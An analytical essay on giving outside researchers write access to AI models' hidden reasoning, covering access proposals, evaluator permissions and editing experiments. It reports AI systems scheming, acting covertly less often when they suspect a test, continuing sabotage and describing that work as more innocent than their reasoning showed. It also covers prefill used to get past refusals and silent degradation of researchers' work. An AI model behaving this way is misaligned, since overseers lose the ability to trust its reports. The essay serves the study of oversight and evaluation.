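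With hidden reasoning, too, a customer who finds a wrong step can't keep the sound steps before it and have the model redo the rest. According to the article, this is a safety matter in its own right, because people increasingly use these models in medicine and law, where unreliable answers can do harm. Someone who favours closing write access can accept this and still hold that a few very harmful misuses would outweigh many small gains in reliability.

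The article proposes a separate, more advanced API for customers who want this control. OpenAI and Google each already run two APIs, and the article calls withholding these features "a policy choice, not a technical limitation". A second API would keep things simple for ordinary customers, but it would do nothing about misuse if anyone could sign up. If the developer screened applicants, access would no longer be open to everyone.

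### Commercial value and private data

O'Reilly's article supports open access but accepts that distillation is a real risk and that it is hard to train a copy on text one can't see. But this is mainly an argument against read access. It applies to write access only to the extent that editing requires reading the hidden text or exposes it. If customers could write the opening of the reasoning but see only the final answer, a copier would have less to train on.

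The strength of the commercial argument also depends on whom distillation harms. If it only costs a developer revenue, the developer has an ordinary business interest in preventing it, and the public may reasonably care more about the research. If copied models also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic says they can, distillation puts other people at risk too, and the argument for closing write access is partly about safety.

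Privacy concerns support a narrower restriction than a ban. A researcher who invents the prompts for an experiment exposes nobody else's details. The risk comes from other people's transcripts, and account binding of the kind Anthropic already uses can guard against it while still allowing most experiments.

### Who decides who may study a model

Open access lets researchers work without anyone's approval, an advantage that no application process can fully reproduce. A student with an ordinary account can test a company's claim about its model, and so can a critic the company would rather not help. This matters if some people who would do good work have no institutional support, or if developers would favour applicants whose projects suit them.

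Some of the people who replied to evhub already thought that developers had too much control over access. One thought it was a mistake to rely on companies to give outside evaluators early access voluntarily, and wanted governments to grant permission instead, though researchers would then depend on the government's approval. Ordinary customer access only partly avoids this problem, because the developer can still close an account, retire a model or change the rules, as Anthropic did with prefill. Only researchers who have already downloaded an open-weight model need no continuing permission.

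### Whether developers can do the research themselves

A supporter of closing write access can answer that the public doesn't need it, because the developer can run the same experiments. Its staff can read and edit all of a model's reasoning without showing it to competitors, and they can test models before release. Anthropic already does some of this by keeping partial-turn prefill for its own audits and publishing results from them.

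Developers also publish unflattering research. Alignment Stress-Testing, the team behind evhub's question, looks for places where Anthropic may be making a mistake. Anthropic's paper *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard training might fail to remove bad behaviour that a model was hiding.

The same commenter doubted that the team would challenge the beliefs on which Anthropic's strategy rests. *Sleeper Agents* showed a problem with standard training, but Anthropic was already investing in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Follow-up work then reported that simple tests of those workings could detect the hidden behaviour, though the commenter thought this result probably wouldn't survive harder testing. Experiments showing serious limits to interpretability, or to the hope that AI systems can do alignment research, would have challenged the strategy more. This is one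 outsider's judgement, but even honest researchers running sound experiments could be biased, because their company's plans can influence which experiments they think of running.

Another commenter was worried that Anthropic had hired so many of the most capable safety researchers. The commenter, who didn't accuse the researchers of acting badly, thought that a workplace influences what people notice in ways that are hard to track. If so, hiring more researchers would increase the amount of internal work without making it more independent.

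Outsiders also depend on the company to tell them what it has found. Evhub warned readers that he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Olli Järviniemi, who also answered the question, thought that months often pass between a discovery inside the company and its publication. A third commenter wanted Anthropic to submit more of its research to peer review, especially its interpretability work.

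Selective publication would matter even if every published result were correct. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d the chance that the developer's tests find it, and q the chance that the developer publishes what it finds. If there are no false alarms, the chance of a flaw when the developer has reported none is

P(flaw | no report) = p(1 − dq) / [p(1 − dq) + 1 − p]

In an invented example, a model has a 30 per cent chance of having a flaw (p), and the developer's tests have an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it exists (d). If the developer always publishes what it finds and reports no flaw, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8 per cent. If it publishes only half of what it finds, the chance falls only to about 20 per cent. Suppose an outside group also tests the model, and its tests find the flaw only half the time, but it always publishes. If its misses are independent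 of the developer's and neither reports a flaw, the chance falls to about 11 per cent, even though the developer still publishes only half of its findings. So a group with weaker methods can still add a good deal of assurance when nobody outside knows how much the developer holds back.

Outside researchers have interests of their own. An alarming result can attract attention and funding, and some outsiders work for competitors, as Sanders did when he urged Anthropic to drop a feature that OpenAI didn't offer. But their interests differ from the developer's, so the two groups are less likely to miss the same things. Internal researchers can find and fix many problems, but people outside the company need some way to check their findings before relying on them.

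Developers have sometimes acted as though they agree. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Greenblatt praised Anthropic for sharing model access with outside safety researchers and wished that other companies would do this more. The commenter added that in 2023 OpenAI let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own examples) when the public could not.

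## The case for giving vetted researchers write access

Under structured access, a developer keeps control of a model but gives particular people extra permissions for particular purposes. OpenAI did this when it let some academics fine-tune GPT-4. For hidden reasoning, the developer would keep its restrictions on the public but give approved researchers write access.

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divide any such arrangement into three parts: which aspect of the model the developer opens, what people may do with it, and who those people are. They thought releasing a model's internal reasoning might make the model easier to jailbreak, but restricting access too tightly could delay safety research. A delay would do the most harm if today's models are fairly safe to study and later ones are not.

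That is a reason to give researchers more access in general, but the published proposals contain much less about write access in particular. Most would let researchers read the reasoning or give them some other kind of access, and the most direct request for prefill is in a forum comment.

### What researchers said they needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed "minimally sufficient access", the least access that lets outside researchers do their work. To find out how much that is, they analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They started with 30 papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020 and added 36 relevant papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded the research area, the model, how its authors accessed the model and which permissions they used.

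Company researchers had far better access. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 relied entirely on models that the authors or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did. Of the other 17 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture. Published papers don't show which projects researchers gave up, but the interviews provide some evidence. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of suitable models could determine whether they pursued a project. One said their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

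Bucknall and Trager's list of permissions doesn't include editing a model's answers or its reasoning. Its five categories are sampling (sending prompts and collecting responses), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and getting information about the model and its training. Modifying internals means changing the numbers inside the model, such as its parameters, not the text it generates. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" that offers more information about each model, token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models.

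Bucknall and Trager's study doesn't cover writing into hidden reasoning, largely because it came out in October 2023, eleven months before OpenAI released o1 and began hiding its reasoning. The study is good evidence that outside researchers need more access than ordinary customers get, but not that they need to write into a model's reasoning.

Bucknall and Trager's recommendation that researchers be able to modify the sampling algorithm, which picks each token, could provide write access by accident. If researchers could supply any algorithm, then in the example of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the algorithm could pick the tokens of "Both numbers are divisible by 7, so" regardless of their probabilities, then return to normal sampling. The model would continue exactly as it would from a prefill. A developer that offered custom sampling but wanted to prevent prefill would therefore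 have to limit the algorithms researchers could use. Bucknall and Trager don't discuss this, and their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice is.

The interviews also help explain why researchers can't do everything on open models. Seven of the twelve interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One described projects on behaviour that small models didn't show, and said even the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable" for this work. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so the argument is now weaker for studies of common abilities, but it still applies to behaviour that researchers find only in the strongest closed models.

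### Where write access fits among evaluators' permissions

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is about a narrower group, outside evaluators who test whether a model has dangerous abilities. It divides their access into three aspects: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

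Write access belongs to the first aspect, which Charnock and colleagues divide by depth. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, some fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals. White-box access lets evaluators see and change the model's internal states and fine-tune it however they choose. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning under black-box access, as something evaluators may view, but they don't list prefill or edited reasoning at any level.

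By these definitions, write access would also be black-box, because the researcher sends and receives text without touching the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, and they consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. If write access belongs at that level, evaluators could reasonably ask for it even in routine tests.

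The depth of access is an imperfect guide to its risk, though. The black-box list also includes helpful-only models and the option to switch off safety classifiers, both of which are useful to someone with bad intentions. This weakens the objections to write access for evaluators who already have those permissions. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and no classifiers gains little from a prefill that gets past refusals, and one who can already read the raw reasoning has most of what someone trying to copy the model would want. This argument doesn't apply to an academic who has no other special permissions and wants write access to the ordinary model.

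The time evaluators get could matter as much as whether they have write access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Resampling 100 times from each sentence, as Macar and colleagues did, would take 20,000 runs for a single 200-sentence piece of reasoning. An evaluator with write access but only a few days and a low limit on requests could be unable to finish the experiment.

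Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can expose a developer's trade secrets and take up its staff's time, but think safeguards from other industries can probably manage both problems. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a related framework from the auditing organisation AVERI also says that audits need deep, secure access to non-public information to be credible.

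### Disclosure proposals ask only for reading

In July 2026, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented a proposal on hidden reasoning at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In the workshop version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they asked developers to give third parties access to models' reasoning and to publish four measures of how useful it is for monitoring:

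- naturalness, or whether people can read it
- faithfulness, or whether it reflects the computation behind the answer
- detection, or how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the proposal in November and added a request for information about each model's basic design. They want "qualified third parties", such as governments and accredited researchers, to have read access to raw, unsummarised reasoning through an API. They do not ask developers to let anyone change the reasoning.

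Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' disclosures full for uplift and partial for everything else, including third-party access. A partial rating typically meant a company had covered only one subject or method, had reported the result in a research paper instead of a model's safety report, or had released summaries instead of raw data. The audit relied on public documents, so it is a better guide to what the companies report than to what they allow in private. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with deeper access.

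One argument for giving third parties the raw reasoning is that someone outside the company could then check the company's scores. Reading the reasoning won't be enough to check faithfulness, because two of the three kinds of test Davies and Bearman recommend involve changing it.

| Test | What it can reveal | Example, where the right answer is 21 | Access a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | The model settled on an answer first and made up the reasons | Add "I think it's 7" to the question. If the answer changes to 7, see whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Read |
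| Perturbation | The model needs to write something, but the content doesn't reflect its real computation | Change a remainder in the working and see whether the answer changes | Read and write |
| Paraphrase | The model has hidden information in its choice of words | Reword the working without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse | Read and write |

An outsider with only the access that Davies and Bearman request could repeat the cue test but would have to trust the developer's results for the other two tests. Their argument for outside verification therefore also supports write access, though they don't ask for it.

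Developers' reports make these tests more important. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman respond by asking for details of a model's design, which can show whether it has other ways to reason. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, also wants companies to report externally verified information about their models' designs. With write access, a researcher could check more directly by deleting or corrupting the reasoning and seeing whether the model still solved the problem.

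### The gap between insiders and outsiders

In summer 2026, Cleo Nardo made a broader case for outside access in *Model access for third-parties*. Nardo warned of a growing "model access gap" between employees of the leading AI companies and outsiders trying to make AI go well, including safety researchers, auditors and academics. Nardo wanted the outside safety community to make closing this gap one of its top priorities for the next six to twelve months.

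The argument is mostly about speed. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up work at time t. If outsiders must use models that are older by a delay δ, the insiders' advantage is

U(t) / U(t − δ)

If U grows exponentially, this ratio stays the same. If U grows faster, the advantage increases even when the delay doesn't. Nardo took figures from a forecasting model in which the best internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold in February 2029, while an AI three months older speeds it up 9-fold, an advantage of about nine to one. Three months later the figures are 1,700 and 84, or about twenty to one. These forecasts assume extremely rapid progress, and Nardo expected them to overstate the gap because outsiders would often do work that AI speeds up less.

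Nardo listed five possible causes of the gap, in order of how severe they were likely to be:

1. companies don't release their best models
2. they release them late
3. they add safeguards that don't apply to employees
4. they charge too much or limit use
5. they keep techniques such as fine-tuning to themselves

Nardo didn't expect the last of these to matter much, because a model that works well for a company's staff should also work well for outsiders.

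A commenter agreed with Nardo but distinguished using AI to speed up work from studying AI, and considered access for the two about equally important. For studying AI, the commenter thought that fine-tuning, access to internals and "the ability to prefill assistant turns" were much more important, and specified in a footnote that prefill here meant what Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill. By this argument, a safety group could get the newest model on the same day as employees, free and with no refusals, and still be unable to test how the model continues from words it didn't write. The commenter discussed only the visible message, not hidden reasoning.

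The same commenter expected outside access to become easier to provide. To protect themselves against dishonest employees and AI systems that misbehave internally, companies will need interfaces that are safe even when their users can't be trusted, and they could then offer those interfaces to outsiders. The commenter also thought the added risk would be small if there were, for example, one outsider with access for every five employees with access. If each person is equally likely to leak or misuse something, that ratio raises the expected number of incidents by 20 per cent. If outsiders are three times as likely to do so, the increase is 60 per cent, so the argument depends on good vetting as well as small numbers.

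### How Claude Fable 5's safeguards reached safety researchers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards in several areas, including AI research, where the model at first gave some users worse help without telling them. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* describes how Anthropic soon reversed this. Lambert, an AI researcher at a non-profit, had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually and lost more trust over the secrecy than over the restriction.

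Secret degradation is especially harmful to experiments because the researcher may record the worse result as a fact about the model's ability, whereas after a refusal they know that the run failed. One person replying to Nardo stopped using Fable for research on unusual model designs because of this worry, even for prompts that the model didn't refuse.

Open refusals also caused trouble. Nardo, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers, had written that safeguards weren't yet a problem, and several people disagreed. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their work on AI control, and that Fable's safeguards affected more of it. Another, who does strategy research at the think tank Forethought, said Fable blocked it fairly often. But a third had used about two million tokens on research into models' internal workings without trouble. These anecdotes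 don't establish a refusal rate, but they show that safeguards aimed at dangerous uses also blocked some work meant to reduce the danger.

Evaluators weren't automatically exempt from Fable's safeguards. A commenter from Apollo said Apollo had no access to Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research. A METR employee wrote that working under the safeguards all the time would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. Another commenter knew of schemes that relaxed cybersecurity safeguards for approved organisations, but didn't know of any for AI research.

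Lambert thought Anthropic should have set up a programme in advance to give academics and non-profit researchers the model without these safeguards. The same reasoning applies to write access, since Anthropic's rules on prefill and edited conversations make no exception for researchers either.

Critics also saw a conflict of interest. In an objection Willison published on 10 June, the writer complained that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and said this would increase "power imbalance". A researcher exemption would help people who study safety, but it would not answer this complaint if Anthropic decided who qualified.

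### Favouritism and dependence on goodwill

A developer that chooses which researchers get access can choose friendly ones. Kembery and colleagues wanted AI companies to publish their access policies, including the criteria for granting and withdrawing access. Rejected applicants could then check whether the company had followed its own rules. But published criteria can still favour insiders, for example by requiring an institutional affiliation, so someone outside the company may also have to review applications.

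Even fairly selected researchers would depend on the developer, which could withdraw write access after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic has tried to limit this problem in a new arrangement with METR. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand that METR remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026).

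These terms protect what METR can publish more than what it can test. The news report mentions laptops, office space and internal tools, but not prefill or edited reasoning. A month earlier, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should be able to see. Unless the terms include write access, the company still decides whether evaluators get it.

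Sometimes the company's agreement isn't enough either. The US government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. A research programme limited to those models would have stopped too, even if Anthropic had wanted to continue it.

### Whether evaluators would complain

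Researchers who depend on special access may be reluctant to criticise its terms. People replying to Nardo pressed METR's staff on whether they could publicly object if a developer refused them access they needed. A METR employee, partly guessing, expected METR to complain privately to the developer before a model's release and publicly afterwards, usually in its evaluation report. The employee expected METR to tell the government too if the lack of access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. The employee added that METR was "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and had options it didn't use.

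One commenter defended some silence about special access, arguing that a developer might offer less of it if every announcement brought requests from other groups. Another answered that companies can easily refuse such requests, and that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them. On write access, the second commenter has the better argument, because if evaluators keep their permissions secret, readers can't tell whether the evaluators edited the reasoning and found no problem or never had the chance to edit it.

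Close cooperation with a developer hasn't kept METR from criticising it. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, and METR still concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR has also disclosed favourable terms, stating that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Neither case shows what METR would do if a developer refused a request. Davies and Bearman ask for clear terms of access. If developers published those terms, evaluators would no longer have to choose between staying silent about a refusal and complaining about it.

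### Researchers without a reputation

Vetting is hardest on unknown researchers, such as a student with no publications and no contacts at an AI company. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a different kind of protection for such people in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They objected that many companies' terms of service forbade the tests that independent researchers need to run. Only a small group chosen by the companies had legal permission, they wrote, and others had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts.

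"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work, including under American laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. To qualify, researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They would have to justify their conduct only afterwards, in court if necessary, so newcomers would not need an established reputation to begin.

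OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to tell honest researchers from malicious ones, and that companies may have to review some exemptions in advance. Because advance review would bring back part of the selection problem, the paper calls for independent third parties to help.

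A safe harbour could protect the student's account if the company objected to a test that used a full-turn prefill, which the API already allows. It would not grant any new technical access, so the server would still reject a request to write the start of Claude's next message or edit its hidden reasoning. Anyone who needs to do either on a closed model needs the developer's permission, and a safe harbour can at most let them build a record of careful work before they apply for it.

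## What safety research has learned by editing reasoning

Write access is worth its risks only if researchers can learn something from it that they couldn't learn by reading. Researchers can see which thoughts accompany a behaviour by reading the reasoning, but editing it can show whether a thought changes the behaviour. In several experiments since 2023, the results of editing have contradicted what a reader would naturally have concluded. However, most of those experiments used small open-weight models, and some of the questions can be answered without outsiders writing anything.

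### From correlation to effect

Suppose a model that repairs code sometimes reports success when the repair has failed. A researcher reads its reasoning from 200 runs and finds a line such as "The user probably won't check this" in half of them. The model falsely reported success in 42 per cent of the runs with the line and 18 per cent of the runs without it.

The same figures could arise even if the line had no effect. Suppose 100 of the tasks were hard and 100 were easy, and the model makes false reports on 50 per cent of hard tasks and 10 per cent of easy ones, whether or not it has written the line. If the line appears in 80 of the hard runs and 20 of the easy ones, there will be 42 false reports in the 100 runs with the line (40 + 2) and 18 in the 100 runs without it (10 + 8). The difference arises because both the line and false reports are more common on hard tasks. A reader who had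 recorded how hard each task was could correct for this, but not for causes they didn't think to record.

An edit keeps the task and the earlier reasoning the same and changes only the line. It estimates

effect = P(behaviour | edited reasoning) − P(behaviour | original reasoning)

To measure this, the researcher takes the reasoning from one hard task and cuts it just after the line. The model continues from there 100 times. The researcher then replaces the line with a neutral one, such as "Next I'll write the report", and the model continues another 100 times. Suppose 50 of the original continuations end in a false report, and 38 of the edited ones do. The estimated effect is −12 percentage points, with a standard error of

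√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between −26 and +2. That range includes zero, so the line may have no effect. With 400 continuations in each group and the same rates, the margin would shrink to 7 points and the range would be −19 to −5.

Even then, the result would hold for one piece of reasoning and one replacement, so a general claim about the model would require testing many of both. Edits can also give misleading results. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate a deleted idea later, which can hide the idea's effect. A model that detects an edit may also act differently because of it.

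### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used edits to test whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning or was already determined before it. All but one of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their main model had 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, they collected 100 reasoning texts, most of them three to six sentences long. They then cut these texts short, had another model insert a mistake, reworded them or replaced them with rows of dots.

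One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those own four or more. The model's own reasoning reached the right answer, 7.2 per cent. The model was plainly using this written reasoning, because when researchers changed 24 to 20 in it, the model carried the error forward and got 6 per cent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

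Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a test of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three tests of school science. A reader would have seen orderly steps leading to an answer in both cases.

Comparing the model's scores with and without reasoning would not have revealed this pattern. On a test of logic questions, reasoning raised the score by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended more on the reasoning there than on any other test except algebra. The reasoning was evidently changing answers from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, or from one wrong option to another.

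Rewording the reasoning made little difference to the scores, which suggests that no useful information was hidden in the model's choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no benefit, so extra computing time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. These results are reassuring about a 2023 model whose reasoning was a few sentences long, but they are much weaker evidence about models that reason for thousands of words after heavy reinforcement learning.

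The kind of edit matters too. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small open-weight models on four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, a model changed at most 20 per cent of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models changed far more answers when the replacement was an argument for the wrong answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model then changed over half of its answers, although reasoning had helped accuracy least on that task.

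The models didn't need the reasoning, as the dots showed, but often followed it when it was there, as the wrong argument showed. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered or that it mattered a great deal, and would have been only partly right. The result with the dots is the more worrying one for someone who wants to catch a model's bad intentions by reading its reasoning, because it means the model can reach its answer without writing down why. Each combination was tested on only 50 answers, so a rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points.

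### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected its answer, which replacing the whole text can't show. They used ten hard maths problems that their open-weight model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so that the answer had room to change. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

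Researchers first stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. Calculations seemed to matter most. But this method doesn't capture the effect a sentence has through later text. If a plan on line 5 leads to a calculation on line 50, an answer forced on line 6 won't reflect the plan's contribution.

For their main test they let the model regenerate everything that followed. They compared continuations that kept a sentence with continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place, using 100 runs for each. They measured the gap between the two sets of answers as

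importance = Σ P(a | without the sentence) × log [P(a | without) / P(a | with)], summed over every answer a

This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions and larger the more they differ. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the answers than calculations, which often followed almost automatically once the model had chosen a plan.

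In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first allowed four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, since 5 × 4 is 20. The model's answer depends on whether it reconsiders the first digit.

The study covers only 20 solutions from one model, and its three measures of a sentence's importance agreed only loosely. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a sentence and measured the change in later ones, but the results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. The finding about plans is plausible, but it would need repeating on larger models and on tasks other than maths.

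*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) asked a similar question about refusals. Developers hope that a reasoning model will consider whether a request is harmful before it answers, and its reasoning often reads as if it does. Ri and colleagues had three leading AI models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the reasoning switched between refusal and compliance, they cut it off at two points, one before the switch and one after, and sampled 100 answers from each.

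About 74 per cent of these changes came when the outcome was already almost certain, with at least 95 per cent of answers on one side. The model appeared to be weighing the request, but this seldom affected what it did, and a human monitor could not have seen that from the text.

Whether a model refused was also settled early in its reasoning. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off a fifth of the way through and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. They measured how much the answers varied using 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This equals 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The average was below 0.2 in all four models. A steady refusal rate of 5 or 95 per cent would give 0.19.

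These tests made the models answer straight after the cut, so they may have missed sentences that affect the answer through later reasoning, a weakness that Bogdan and colleagues identified. This is less of a concern because turning reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. Where it did change outcomes, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

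### A sign of refusal that rarely causes it

The clearest example of reading and editing reasoning leading to different conclusions is in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that refuses some political questions. In 96 per cent of refusals, the model's reasoning ended as soon as it began, leaving an empty passage.

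Rager and colleagues tested whether skipping the reasoning makes the model refuse. They forced an empty passage on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered, and it refused three, including one about types of tea. By the formula above, the effect is 3 percentage points (3 per cent − 0 per cent), with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 8.5.

Careful readers would have had some doubt, since only 60 per cent of the empty passages came with a refusal. Others came before short, harmless answers or longer ones that followed official Chinese positions. But they couldn't have got the 3 per cent figure from reading alone. That figure doesn't settle the matter for political questions, because all 100 test questions were harmless. An empty passage might still make a refusal more likely where the model already tends to refuse.

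Rager and colleagues also used prefill to map what models refuse to discuss. Their program gets a model to name subjects it may avoid, then checks each one with ordinary requests. The check is essential because the researcher's opening words could lead the model to name a subject it does not refuse to discuss.

They first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data cover 36 kinds of request it should refuse. The program found 83 per cent of them. Asking the model directly found 77 per cent with fewer prompts, so prefill added little. Prefill was more useful on the DeepSeek model, where it found subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed. It also found such refusals in a compressed copy of a model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained to remove them. Perplexity's own fixed set of test questions had detected no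 such refusals in the retrained model.

The program also worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, through the prefill feature that Anthropic then offered to everyone. Rager and colleagues told the model to reason in a marked section of its visible reply and wrote the start of that section themselves. The same experiment would fail on Anthropic's newer models.

### Reasoning about being tested

Edits may matter most where a model's reasoning mentions the experiment itself. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo studied scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing other aims. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7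 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

The trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They could have become more honest, or better at recognising when to behave. Researchers can't tell which by reading the reasoning alone, because both explanations predict fewer covert actions and more remarks about tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that models schemed more when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and less when researchers added them. At least part of a measured reduction in scheming may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

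OpenAI's announcement gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the size determines how far to trust the headline figures. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, s₁ its rate of covert actions in those runs and s₀ its rate in the others. Then

observed rate = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀

In a hypothetical case, a model acts covertly in 2 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If training raises the share of test runs in which it suspects a test from 20 to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the observed rate of covert action falls from 8.4 to 3.6 per cent. The model looks more than twice as safe but would behave as before in real use. Editing the model's reasoning lets researchers estimate the two rates separately, though imperfectly, because the model may still recognize a test after someone deletes the sentence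 mentioning it.

OpenAI gave Apollo special, rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the duration of the project. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, while OpenAI led most of the training and ran the infrastructure. OpenAI describes Apollo's access as being for inspecting the reasoning and doesn't say in its announcement whether Apollo could also write into it. The project is therefore a precedent for outsiders reading hidden reasoning and for editing it in partnership with a developer, but not clearly for independent write access.

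Apollo had no such arrangement when it received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo also cited the time these experiments would take, and Anthropic reported that it gave no formal assessment. Deleting the remarks, as the earlier study had done with o3, would have been an obvious experiment, although Apollo didn't name it.

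Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being in a test, and concluded that awareness of being tested had probably reduced concerning behaviour modestly. Unlike text edits, this method can target awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Continuing what another model began

Some tests give a model a whole prefilled history of bad conduct. Wang and colleagues define a misalignment-continuation evaluation as a test of whether a model will continue seriously harmful actions already started in such a history. Researchers use this method because waiting for a model to misbehave on its own often produces nothing to measure.

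In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute gave four Claude models the role of research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage. This result doesn't rule out rare sabotage. If a tester runs 297 independent trials and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (3 ÷ 297), and a company's agents may carry out far more than 297 tasks.

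The institute therefore used a separate model to produce realistic sabotage attempts, then cut them off at various points and presented them to the tested models as their own earlier work. These histories could include reasoning as well as actions. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

The institute also compared what the models wrote in their reasoning with what they told users. In 65 per cent of the cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued, Mythos Preview presented its work as more innocent than its reasoning showed. The rate was 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute couldn't explain the difference, which it could find only because it was allowed both to write the history and to read the reasoning that followed.

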